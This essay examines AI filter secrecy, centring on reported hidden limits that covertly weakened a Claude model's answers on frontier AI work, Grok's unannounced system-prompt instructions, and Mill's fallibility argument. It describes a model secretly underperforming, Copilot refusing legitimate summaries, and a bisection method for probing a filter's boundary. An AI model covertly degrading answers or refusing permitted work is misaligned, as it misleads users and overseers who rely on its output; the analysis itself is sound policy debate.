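The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the original text quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The effect on those few customers could be much larger than the average. The filter would weaken 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users and sent 1%.

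Anthropic had therefore published the rule and said that it would hide each application. Someone who had read page 13 knew that some answers would be worse, but not which ones. The practice was a deep secret to everyone else, because they didn't know that anything was being hidden.

#### What the critics objected to

Many people attacked the policy within hours, for different reasons. Lambert mainly objected to the deception. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI" and wrote that he could no longer trust it in his own field. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research group Forethought, makes a related point. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. The hidden limits made the system fall short without disclosing it, whatever the model had learned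 in training.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports three criticisms of the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

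Understanding AI reported that academic critics thought the limits would interfere with benchmarking. A researcher who tests a secretly weakened model publishes a wrong result without knowing it.

Only some of these complaints are about secrecy. Howard's would apply equally if every user knew what the filter was doing. Neyshabur's example may be overstated, since the filter targeted work on frontier language models, but a cancer researcher who got a bad answer could not check whether the filter had caused it.

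#### The defense and the reversal

About a day and a half after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. In a statement that Willison quoted, it apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users can probe a visible filter, so the filter has to be robust, which takes time. According to the company, it could target an invisible filter more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

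In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the real reason for hiding the limits was that a person trying to evade a filter can learn from every notice whether their latest wording worked. The developer then has to block a much wider range of requests to stay ahead. He still calls the hidden limits a serious mistake, because they made people who were never affected suspicious of the answers they got.

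Under the new policy, users can see when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, as they can with Fable's other filters. The change made the filter less accurate, at least at first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

Users can now see when the filter affects them, but outsiders know less about how often it affects users overall. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on June 11, and the passage on these safeguards no longer includes the 0.03% estimate or any replacement. It says only that the classifiers "narrowly target" frontier development and should leave most AI research unaffected.

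### The true reason and the party who asked

The revised card also leaves some doubt about Anthropic's motive. Its section on safeguards gives the risk of accelerating AI as the reason for the limits, but Anthropic kept the model for its own AI research, and the card mentions no exemption for rivals with strong safeguards. A later section calls the first version of these limits "competitive use safeguards". This is weaker evidence, because the phrase could refer to the ban on using Claude to build competing models.

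Mowshowitz considers competition a legitimate reason for the limits and suspects it was part of the motive, but he criticizes Anthropic for presenting the limits purely as a safety measure. One reader suggested that Anthropic may have trained Fable on internal documents and feared the model would reveal trade secrets. Users need to know which reason applies, because a filter that only protects trade secrets could be much narrower than one that slows dangerous AI development.

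Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". This standard is reasonable, but Anthropic's own hidden limits would not have met it.

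Everyone at least knew that the government had made the decision, so Anthropic could dispute it in public. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Fable would fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine coding and debugging when access returned on July 1, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If officials had instead privately asked for a stricter coding filter, users would have seen only an overcautious model and blamed the company.

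A person who can't find out who asked for a restriction may be unable to challenge it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), several users and two states sued federal officials over the removal of social media posts, and the Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing to sue. The plaintiffs could not adequately link the removals to the officials, partly because the platforms also had their own reasons to remove such posts.

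Forethought warns that governments could put similar pressure on AI companies once they have the tools to alter answers secretly. A developer could apply such a change to one political party, or even one person. Few people would notice, and the developer could make and undo the change quickly.

### Grok's unannounced instructions

Anthropic at least published its rule. In 2025, xAI twice had to explain unannounced instructions in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation.

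In February, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it. The instruction filtered Grok's answers by excluding some sources. Users could find it only because xAI had chosen to let Grok reveal its instructions.

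On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not name the person. It then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

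Publishing Grok's instructions proved useful in July, when Grok posted praise of Hitler. Anyone could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that the company then deleted that line. But xAI later blamed outdated instructions that a software update had brought back for 16 hours. Published instructions help outsiders only if they match what the model receives, and xAI gave outsiders no reliable way to check this.

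### What developers disclose about training data

Users can sometimes persuade a chatbot to reveal its instructions, but it can't list the documents its developer removed before training, so outsiders depend almost entirely on what the developer publishes.

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models to find out how developers filter harmful text. For most models, the developers had not released the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. The survey lists ten models whose reports did not mention any such filtering, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. The list is not quite right about GPT-4, because OpenAI wrote in an appendix that it had used classifiers and a word list to reduce the amount of sexual text. A developer may filter text without reporting it, so readers of the other reports can't tell whether there was a filter.

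Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that developers had become less open. Google released C4 in filtered and unfiltered versions, which let outsiders study what its word list removed. More recent reports often follow standard templates for documenting data and models, but describe filtering only in general terms. The Gemma report mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content", but doesn't define such content or give a threshold or the amount removed.

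The survey covers models released up to about the end of 2024, but two reports from 2026 suggest that little has changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains its quality filters in detail but gives safety filtering only one paragraph. That paragraph says that the developer, Reflection, removed sexual content and some kinds of personal data, including data "undesirable on integrity grounds". A reader can't tell what that phrase covers. Reflection argues that publishing a model's weights lets researchers inspect it, but the weights don't show which documents were removed.

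Anthropic is even vaguer about the training data for Fable 5. It says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". That description would fit a filter that removed only spam as well as one that removed most text about virology.

Developers could say much more, as the Allen Institute for AI did when it published the steps and document counts for Olmo 3. Commercial developers have reasons unrelated to safety for keeping quiet, since a good data recipe is valuable to competitors and a detailed list of sources could help copyright owners sue.

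### The case for secrecy

An argument for hiding a filter's criteria on safety grounds needs four premises:

1. Some people want to get around the filter and would use what they learned about it.
2. Hiding the criteria makes this much harder.
3. Secrecy costs honest users less than openness would.
4. A smaller secret would not work as well.

People try to get around filters. According to Mowshowitz, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took a few hours to get Mythos 5 to help with a single hacking request and two days to extend the method to longer tasks. Attackers would presumably work faster if they had a list of the wordings that work.

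It is unclear how much hiding a filter's criteria slows down people trying to evade it. Suppose an engineer at a rival company has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to certain to trigger the filter. If the filter shows a notice when triggered, the engineer can try the middle version, discard half the list according to the result, and repeat until they find the boundary, which takes at most ten requests.

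Without a notice, the engineer has to judge from the quality of the answers whether the filter is acting. If the model's code normally works 80% of the time but only 50% of the time when the filter weakens it, the engineer needs about 25 attempts at each step to be roughly 95% sure, or 250 in all. If the weakened code works 75% of the time, each step takes about 750 attempts, or 7,500 in all. A hidden limit is therefore hard to detect only if it changes the answers very little, and such a limit does little to slow the rival.

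A well-funded laboratory could test for hidden filtering because it can afford thousands of attempts and can measure whether its training code runs faster, but a graduate student with one puzzling answer has little way to tell whether it was filtered. Hiding the filtering therefore works best against people the developer has no reason to stop. The developer might notice the laboratory's probing and ban its account, but it could do that with a visible filter too.

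The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a developer can keep a filter's exact thresholds secret but should not rely on hiding its existence. Anthropic seems to have accepted this for more dangerous subjects. Its filters for biology and hacking were visible from the start, and it says outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them.

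#### What secrecy costs honest users

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's narrow, invisible filter is a worse choice than a wide, visible one, despite the real advantage of affecting fewer requests. For example, a visible filter might catch 3,000 requests in a million where the invisible one catches 300. If the invisible filter makes users doubt 3% of their answers, they doubt 30,000 in a million. The 3% is only a guess, but if doubting a good answer is as bad for a user as getting one from Opus 4.8, the invisible filter does more damage once users doubt more than about 2,700 answers in a million.

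Secretly weakening answers would be defensible only with a far more accurate filter than the one in the earlier example, or after an investigation had already identified a particular user as dangerous. It is most tempting when the request is about weapons, because a subtly wrong answer could waste months of a terrorist's work, while a visible block would prompt the terrorist to look elsewhere. But with a filter like the one in the example, the developer would mislead about 2,020 honest people for every wrongdoer. Those people might include a doctor treating a patient for nerve agent poisoning, who could call a poison center if the request were blocked but may act on a plausible wrong answer.

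#### Which secrets help

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some of the five secrets than for others. Exact thresholds and borderline examples could help an attacker a lot, and a detailed list of prohibited weapons questions might be hazardous in itself. Revealing the general rule would help far less, since anyone trying to build a weapon already expects a filter for weapons. Knowing the true reason for the filter or who asked for it would hardly ever help anyone evade it. A security agency may need to hide how it learned of a threat, but it can usually still disclose that it asked for a filter.

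If a developer published a list of the documents it removed from training data, someone could use it to retrain an open-weight model on the missing material. That is a good reason to keep a list of weapons papers private, but not a list of swear words. A developer could also publish the share of pages that a filter removed in every category, including medicine and weapons, without helping anyone restore the missing knowledge.

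### Tests of publicity

Philosophers have proposed ways to tell acceptable secrets from unacceptable ones. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing its maxim, the rule behind it, would defeat the maxim's purpose or inevitably turn everyone against it. The table applies this test to five maxims a developer might have.

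| Maxim | Would announcing it defeat its purpose? |
|---|---|
| We keep the exact threshold of our weapons filter secret. | No |
| We filter some subjects that we do not list anywhere. | Not necessarily, but many users would object |
| We weaken some answers about AI development without saying which. | Only partly, but many users would object |
| We call a filter a safety measure when its main purpose is to slow competitors. | Yes |
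| We block what officials ask us to block and let users think it was our idea. | Yes |

The Fable limits are the difficult case. Anthropic announced its maxim, but a rival who read page 13 still wouldn't have known which answers to distrust. Opposition ended the policy, but an outcry on social media does not show that everyone would object, and some critics disliked the filter itself. Willison welcomed the visible version but would have preferred that Anthropic drop the whole category.

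Kant held that a maxim that fails his test is unjust, but he recognized that one that passes may be unjust too, because someone powerful enough can announce an unfair rule and ignore the resistance. For example, a company with the best model on the market could openly refuse to help its critics and still keep most of its customers.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) adds a way to judge the rule itself. Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. They also know that the principles will be public. Rawls meant this for a society's basic institutions, not a company's products, but the same test is useful here. Someone who might turn out to be a biologist, a patient or the victim of an attack could easily accept a secret threshold for a weapons filter. They would be much less likely to accept secretly wrong answers, because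 they would be far more likely to receive one than to be saved by one.

Some philosophers reject publicity as a requirement. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, if the results are better. A developer could defend hidden limits in this way, but it would be the only judge of whether the results were better, and it stands to gain from slowing its rivals.

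#### Thompson on the decision to keep a secret

*Democratic Secrecy* (1999), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, starts from a dilemma. Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about, but some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details. For example, police can't catch speeding drivers with unmarked cars if they publish the cars' locations. Thompson concludes that secrecy is justifiable only if people can openly debate the decision to keep the secret. The public can discuss whether to allow unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are.

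Thompson's test is more demanding than Kant's because it requires an actual debate. A company can carry out Kant's test in private and will probably conclude that it passes. Officials can make a debate possible by publishing the general policy and hiding only the details, or by keeping the secret for a limited time and then publishing it.

Thompson was writing about governments, which can force people to obey. A company's customers can leave, so it may owe them less. But customers can't leave over something they don't know about, and a few companies control the most capable models, which limits customers' alternatives.

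By Thompson's standard, the original Fable policy did fairly badly. Anthropic made the decision privately and disclosed it on the day of the launch, deep in a very long document. But the disclosure made possible a debate that changed the policy within two days. If the company had hidden the rule as well, the limits might still be in place.

A developer could meet the standard for a weapons filter. Before launch, it could announce that it will keep the thresholds secret, explain why, name the people who approved the decision and set a date to review it. It could then regularly publish how many requests on each subject the filter caught and how many of those were harmless. For training data, it could publish the categories and amounts it removed, and explain separately why it is withholding any list of documents. Outsiders would still need independent tests or disclosure laws to verify these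 statements.

The reaction to Fable also gave AI companies a reason to keep hidden limits secret, since Anthropic drew criticism by disclosing its own and a competitor that said nothing about similar limits would have avoided it. Forethought suggests that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed filters that change or weaken answers for some requests, and to disclose any other filters prominently. Outsiders could rarely catch a company breaking such a pledge, but its employees could, and they could cite a clear promise when reporting it.

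## Mill's argument from fallibility

A developer that hides its filtering criteria makes it harder for anyone to show that the criteria are wrong. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues more generally against silencing people because it makes errors harder to correct. He was thinking mainly of the laws and social pressure that kept people from voicing religious and political opinions. The argument from fallibility is the first of four grounds for free discussion that he lists at the end of his second chapter. It is useful for judging filters because it doesn't assume that the silenced opinion is true or that those who silence it have bad motives.

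### The argument step by step

Mill's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. To silence an opinion is to decide a question for other people without letting them hear the other side.
2. Nobody is infallible.
3. A fallible person is justified in relying on a belief only while others are free to refute it.
4. Silencing an opinion takes away that freedom, so the silencer is no longer justified in relying on the belief that led to the silencing.

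Mill's argument begins with the claim that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". He later explains that the assumption lies in "the undertaking to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the opposing case, rather than in feeling sure of a doctrine. A censor who is only 60% sure therefore makes the same assumption as one who is certain, because both act as if nobody else needed to check.

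Mill thought nearly everyone accepts the second step in theory and ignores it in practice. People who distrust their own judgment rely on what "the world" thinks, but for most of them "the world" means their own party, church or class. Mill gives the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who authorized the persecution of Christians even though Mill considered him perhaps the wisest and most humane ruler of his time. Mill says anyone who wants to punish an opinion should first be sure they are wiser than Marcus Aurelius.

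In the third and most important step, Mill asks why people hold as many sensible opinions as they do, given how poor most individual judgment is. He answers that people can correct their errors through experience and discussion. Confidence in a belief should therefore come from the challenges it has survived. Even the Catholic Church, he notes, hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares someone a saint. He adds that people could not be as sure of Newton's physics as they are if nobody were allowed to question it.

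A simple calculation shows how surviving a challenge can justify confidence. Suppose a scientist is 80% sure of a belief. If the belief is false, open criticism has a 75% chance of exposing the error within a year, and if it is true, nobody will refute it. When a year passes without a refutation, the probability that the belief is true rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 94%

If a law forbids criticism, nobody would have spoken up either way, so the same quiet year is no evidence and the scientist should still be only 80% sure.

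The calculation also suggests that Mill's third step is too strong. The ban keeps the scientist from becoming more confident, but it doesn't destroy the evidence the scientist already had. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen made a similar criticism in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He wrote that there are plenty of reasons not to forbid people to deny that London Bridge exists, but that the fear of weakening the proof of its existence is not one of them. A ban on criticism therefore does the most damage when a belief is uncertain and hard to check otherwise. A developer's estimate of how likely an answer is to lead to an attack is such a belief, because no experiment can measure a chance so small.

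### Acting on uncertain judgment

Mill himself raises the most obvious objection. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. People have to act on their best judgment even though it may be wrong, so why shouldn't they also suppress opinions they honestly consider dangerous?

Mill answers that presuming a belief true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. A government can collect a tax while economists attack it in the newspapers, and the attacks may persuade the government to repeal it. If the government also bans criticism of the tax, it loses its best means of discovering that the tax was a mistake.

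A filter can resemble the tax or the ban. Mill's reply allows a developer to act on its judgment by blocking requests about making nerve agents while critics publicly dispute the filter. If the developer also removed articles arguing that chemistry filters are too strict, it would be protecting its judgment from refutation.

Mill writes that without complete freedom to contradict a belief, nobody can have rational assurance of being right. His reply does not address cases where people have to act without that assurance. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a building is on fire should get everyone out. Similarly, a developer with weak evidence of a catastrophic risk may be right to filter, as in the earlier example of the blocking rule.

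But an evacuation ends within the hour, once the fire brigade has checked the building, whereas a filter can stay in place for years. Any error in it keeps hindering honest users until someone finds it. The fallibility argument therefore can't rule out filtering on weak evidence, but it gives a developer who filters on that basis a strong reason to let others test the evidence.

### Harm as the reason for silencing

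A censor may suppress an opinion without caring whether it is false. In Mill's time, defenders of religious laws often argued that belief in God was too useful to society to be put at risk. Likewise, a developer that removes weapons research objects to what people might do with it, not to its accuracy.

Mill responds that this only moves the assumption of infallibility from an opinion's truth to its usefulness, because "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion". People can be as wrong about whether an idea is harmful as about whether it is true. Mill thought Marcus Aurelius made this mistake. The emperor didn't believe in Christianity, but he persecuted it because he thought the old religion held society together and the new one would dissolve it.

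Mill adds that the truth of a belief is part of its usefulness, so nobody can debate fairly whether a belief is harmful while the law forbids anyone to argue that it is true. This argument works well for religious doctrines but badly for information about making weapons. Bostrom defines information hazards as risks that arise from true information. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous because it works, so proving that it is accurate does nothing to defend it.

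The first part of Mill's response still applies. A developer who says that a text would help someone cause mass harm is making factual claims about who might read it, what they already know, and what else they would need. Experts can be wrong about any of these.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu is a good example. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that two journals leave out key details of experiments that had made the virus spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more evidence, the board unanimously supported publishing one paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish the other. The reversal shows that well-informed people's judgment of danger can change within months when others are able to argue with it. It doesn't prove that the papers were safe, because the second decision may have been the mistaken one.

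### Instructions and the corn dealers

Mill's argument is about opinions, and a weapon recipe doesn't look like one. The third chapter of *On Liberty* begins with an example that helps to distinguish speech that should be free from speech the law may punish. Mill says a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers (grain merchants) starve the poor. But the law may punish someone who delivers the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because there it is "a positive instigation to some mischievous act".

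Readers often take this as an exception for harmful opinions. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson rejects that reading in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society* (2000) and defends an absolutist one, on which people may express any opinion, however harmful. On this view, the speaker outside the house is starting a riot rather than expressing an opinion.

The legal scholar Vincent Blasi reads the example in much the same way in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* (2024). He points out that Mill never considers how many more people a newspaper reaches than a man shouting in the street. If the amount of harm decided the matter, the newspaper might well be worse.

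Blasi also stresses that Mill's absolute protection covers only "thought and discussion", not all speech. He cites the philosopher Christopher Macleod, who observes that Mill's argument applies only to statements that can be true or false. Other scholars find the protection less absolute. David Brink argues in *Millian Principles, Freedom of Expression, and Hate Speech* (2001) that Mill's own reasons could justify some limits on hate speech, because such speech hinders the deliberation that Mill wanted to protect. This disagreement matters for offensive opinions, but much less for weapon recipes, which both sides could leave outside the absolute protection.

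Grammar alone can't separate instructions from opinions. "Heat the mixture for an hour" is neither true nor false, but every recipe implies that following it will produce the result, and that claim can be false. Mill explicitly includes scientific and practical subjects in the freedom of opinion. Blasi's reading offers a better test, the purpose of the communication. A paper on how a virus spreads contributes to knowledge even if someone could misuse it, whereas step-by-step help for a person who has announced a plan to poison a reservoir contributes to a crime.

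The last chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* supports this distinction. Mill says that people must be free to advise others to do anything those others are free to do. He does not extend this freedom to advice on killing people.

The corn-dealer example is hard to apply to filters because it depends on circumstances. Developers filter training data long before anyone asks the model a question, so they have no speaker or audience to consider. An output filter can at least use the conversation. But a chatbot's private answer resembles neither a newspaper article nor a speech to a mob. It goes to one person, who may be about to act on it, and the developer usually can't tell whether that person is a poisoner or a toxicologist. The example therefore gives more support to a filter that responds to signs of intent than to one that blocks a whole subject.

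### Private developers and other sources

A defender of filtering could reasonably say that a developer silences nobody by removing a web page from a model's training data. The page can stay online, where readers can still find it, and users can ask a different model about it.

Mill thought that the public, as well as governments, could silence people. He wrote that in England social stigma suppressed unpopular opinions more effectively than the law did, since losing one's livelihood can be as bad as prison. Blasi thinks digital technology has not made this idea obsolete. Some private companies can now influence public opinion at least as much as the law does.

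But Blasi notes that Mill worried about pressure to conform to majority opinion. Mill did not discuss private rules that serve the purposes of limited settings, such as schools and workplaces. A coding assistant that declines to discuss religion seems to belong in this category, but a general chatbot that people use instead of a search engine does not. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, expects people to get more and more of their information through AI as companies build it into search engines, email and word processors.

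Mill was concerned about the audience's loss as well as the author's freedom. He complained that censors "exclude every other person from the means of judging". The philosopher Étienne Brown makes a related point in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), arguing that government limits on a chatbot's answers can frustrate users' free-speech interests even when users can say whatever they like.

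How much the audience loses depends on the alternatives. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarize a published report and a magazine article on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot refused, citing blocked content, and refused again when El Touny repeated the request. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries. Copilot's refusal was a nuisance for anyone who could use those models, but El Touny points out that some people may have access only to Copilot, for example because of where they work.

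*R1dacted* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, distinguishes "local" restrictions, where one model refuses a subject that other models discuss, from "global" ones, where models across the industry refuse it. Local restrictions often reflect one company's policies or politics, while global ones usually concern serious harm or illegal content.

Global restrictions therefore tend to have better reasons behind them, but their mistakes are harder to correct because no other model gives users the missing answer. Developers also often copy one another's filters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When ten companies adopt the same blocklist, their agreement reflects a single judgment. Mill similarly warned about people who trust "the world" when they mean their own circle.

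Other sources also help only people who know they need them, and users usually can't see a gap in the training data the way they could see Copilot's refusal.

The third step of Mill's argument applies to a developer's confidence in its own filter, even if every text the filter removes remains available in every library. The developer still needs some reason to believe that the filter removes the right texts. If outsiders can't see the criteria, their silence is no more reassuring than silence under a law that forbids criticism. The objection about private developers may show that a filter violates nobody's freedom of speech, but it doesn't show that the filter removes the right texts.

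### Whether Mill's assumptions still hold

Surviving criticism is good evidence only if criticism tends to expose errors. Blasi lists several ways digital technology may have made this less likely. People have far more to read and less time to judge it. They can more easily avoid opposing views, and the companies that decide what they see select for clicks rather than accuracy. Organized groups can drown out an argument with other messages or harass its author into silence.

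In the earlier calculation, if the chance that criticism exposes a false belief within a year falls from 75% to 20%, a year without a refutation raises the scientist's confidence from 80% to only about 83%, instead of 94%. Open discussion then provides much less assurance than Mill hoped, which weakens the case for trusting public debate. This doesn't strengthen the case for trusting a censor, because a ban on criticism provides no assurance.

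Mill was also less optimistic about debate than people often suppose. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood" and listed religious movements that persecution had crushed. He thought truth's only real advantage was that people keep rediscovering it. Blasi notes that Mill complained in 1836 that people read too much and too quickly to read well, yet still published *On Liberty* 23 years later.

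Blasi concludes that Mill's central ideas survive. Mill defended free discussion as a general rule because he thought its benefits as a whole far outweighed its harms. Blasi doubts that faster communication changes that comparison. Some of the worst new practices, such as deliberate disinformation, were never part of the "discussion" that Mill protected.

One of the changes is more troubling for dangerous knowledge. Blasi observes that speakers with destructive aims now need to convince only a tiny fraction of their audience. A weapon recipe needs only one capable reader. Once that reader has it, discussion offers no remedy, because nobody can refute a recipe that works the way a newspaper can correct another's false rumor about a corn dealer. Mill's defense of open debate depends on people being able to undo mistakes, so it is much weaker when a single mistake could kill millions of people.

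### Contesting content and contesting the criterion

A person can object to a filtering decision by contesting the content, arguing that the filter has misjudged a particular text or request. A historian might say, for example, that an article on gas attacks in the First World War is not a guide to making gas. A person can also contest the criterion, arguing that the rule itself is wrong, perhaps because it treats all chemistry of a certain kind as dangerous or sets the threshold too low.

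Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn't seek truth, people do* uses Mill to make this distinction about automated content moderation. The institute, which supports work on AI and human flourishing, notes that when a system removes a post, the user can appeal to a human moderator, who compares the post with a written policy. But someone else has already decided what counts as harm and which claims are open to debate, so users may dispute the verdict, but "they cannot contest the boundaries in which a decision is made".

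Mill's argument applies to both complaints, but the second matters more because a wrong criterion produces thousands of wrong verdicts rather than one, and an appeals process will confirm them all. The criterion also rests on the developer's opinion that material of a certain kind is dangerous, offensive or useless, and the developer may be mistaken about this even when the material itself contains no opinion.

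This suggests a compromise in which developers restrict dangerous content but let anyone challenge the criterion. Mill would have been suspicious of it. He rejected a similar compromise that would have let religious dissenters argue that their beliefs were harmless but not that they were true. He thought a debate about harm was unfair if one side couldn't use its best argument.

The compromise works better for weapons than for religion. Critics of a biology filter can argue, without revealing dangerous details, that textbooks already contain the information, that the equipment is hard to get, or that the filter blocks vaccine research. But some arguments do require the restricted content. If the best reason to think a protocol is harmless is that its fourth step fails, a critic has to discuss that step. A small group of reviewers with access to the material could hear that argument in private,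 but they would be a weaker check than what Mill called "a standing invitation to the whole world", especially if the developer chose reviewers who already agreed with the developer.

Users can't settle the matter by arguing with the model, either. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark inspired by *On Liberty*, tests whether nine leading models change their stance on debatable issues when given arguments for one side or both. This is a useful measure of how models handle political questions, but a developer has good reason to make a safety filter hard to bypass with arguments, because an attacker can invent a convincing story about vaccine research. Even if a user talks a model into answering, the filtering criterion stays the same for everyone else, so critics have to take their arguments to the people who set it.

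### Four test items

The fallibility argument applies differently to different material. The table covers four items a developer might restrict, and lists what a filter would remove separately from the judgment behind the filter.

| Item | Does it express an opinion? | The developer's opinion about it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol for making a virus more contagious | Mostly not | It would help someone cause mass harm |
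| Claim that contradicts medical consensus | Yes | It is false, and people who believe it will get hurt |
| Historical text containing slurs | Often | It will make the model abusive or offend users |
| Question about training AI models | No, but the answer may | Answering would speed up dangerous AI development |

#### A pathogen protocol

The argument gives the protocol itself little protection. A list of laboratory steps is not an attempt to persuade anyone, and it could cause enormous and irreversible harm. Some scientific knowledge is still at stake, because other researchers can't check a result if they can't see how someone produced it.

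Mill's discussion of the sale of poisons is a closer parallel than his example of the corn dealers. People buy poison for useful purposes as well as for murder, so he opposed a general ban. He also opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose. This would make a murderer much easier to catch while hardly inconveniencing an honest buyer.

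AI developers' verification programs combine elements of Mill's register and the certificate he rejected. His worry about certificates still applies to a retired virologist with no institution to vouch for them. But a register works mainly by helping the police after the crime, which is too late for a pandemic. It would also do little to deter an attacker who expects to die. The most dangerous protocols therefore seem to justify stricter control than Mill wanted for poisons.

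People can still challenge the judgment that a protocol is among the most dangerous, and they can do much of this in public. For example, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist included "firefly luciferase", and anyone can argue, without helping a weapon maker, that the term does not belong on a list meant to catch biological weapons research. Disputes about individual protocols would have to go to reviewers who can keep the details confidential, as happened with the H5N1 papers.

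#### A heterodox medical claim

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many ulcers, and in 2005 they won the Nobel Prize for the discovery. A misinformation classifier trained on the medical consensus of 1983 would probably have flagged their claim.

Mill's argument for protecting opinions applies most directly to this item, because the claim is an opinion on a scientific subject and may be true. The developer's judgment that the claim is dangerous also depends heavily on the judgment that it is false, so anyone who wants to contest the criterion has to be free to defend the claim.

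Most claims that contradict medical consensus are wrong, and some kill people. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that bogus medical advice can spread faster than corrections and do irreversible damage. It describes Mill's answer as a bet that falsehoods are harder to dislodge if nobody can rebut them. That bet looks risky on a social network, where a person may see the claim but never the rebuttal.

If a user asks whether a vitamin cures cancer, a chatbot can explain both what supporters of the claim believe and why the evidence is against them. A developer that trains its model to report the evidence is taking part in the debate rather than silencing one side. Refusing to discuss the claim would be closer to silencing, and filtering it out of the training data could make the model worse at explaining what is wrong with it. A developer can block dosing instructions for a poisonous "cure" while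 still letting the model discuss whether the cure works.

Private companies have misjudged how settled a claim was. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was man-made, and it stopped in May, after scientists had publicly called for a fuller investigation of the virus's origin. The reversal doesn't mean the claim was true, but Facebook's users benefited from a debate that had continued where Facebook's rule did not apply.

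#### A historical text containing slurs

Frederick Douglass's 1845 account of his escape from slavery quotes a slaveholder using a racial slur. A filter that deletes any document containing the word would delete Douglass's book along with racist abuse. It would also delete speeches defending slavery, which a reader needs to understand what Douglass was arguing against.

The developer in this case objects only to a word in the book, but the filter removes the book's opinions too. Blasi explains that Mill thought the public should condemn malicious or bigoted ways of arguing, as long as it judged both sides of a dispute by the same standard. That view could support an output filter that keeps a model from insulting users, but not the removal of a historical document from the training data, where the word insults nobody. Even Brink's exception for some hate speech would hardly apply to a book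 that reports such speech to oppose it.

Critics can also easily contest the criterion, because they can examine a list of slurs without endangering anyone. The experiments with 4chan text already cast doubt on the assumption that such language always makes a model worse.

#### A question about training AI models

If Mill's argument protected only the content of opinions, it would hardly apply to the limits Anthropic placed on Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development. A question asserts no opinion that could be silenced, and much of a useful answer is instruction rather than opinion, such as how to split a training run across many computers.

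The judgment behind those limits is different, because it depends on whether such help makes the world more dangerous. Well-informed people disagree about that question of technology and politics, as the dispute over the Fable limits showed. Mill's argument applies even to people who judge in good faith, but those who profit from their own conclusions need critics even more.

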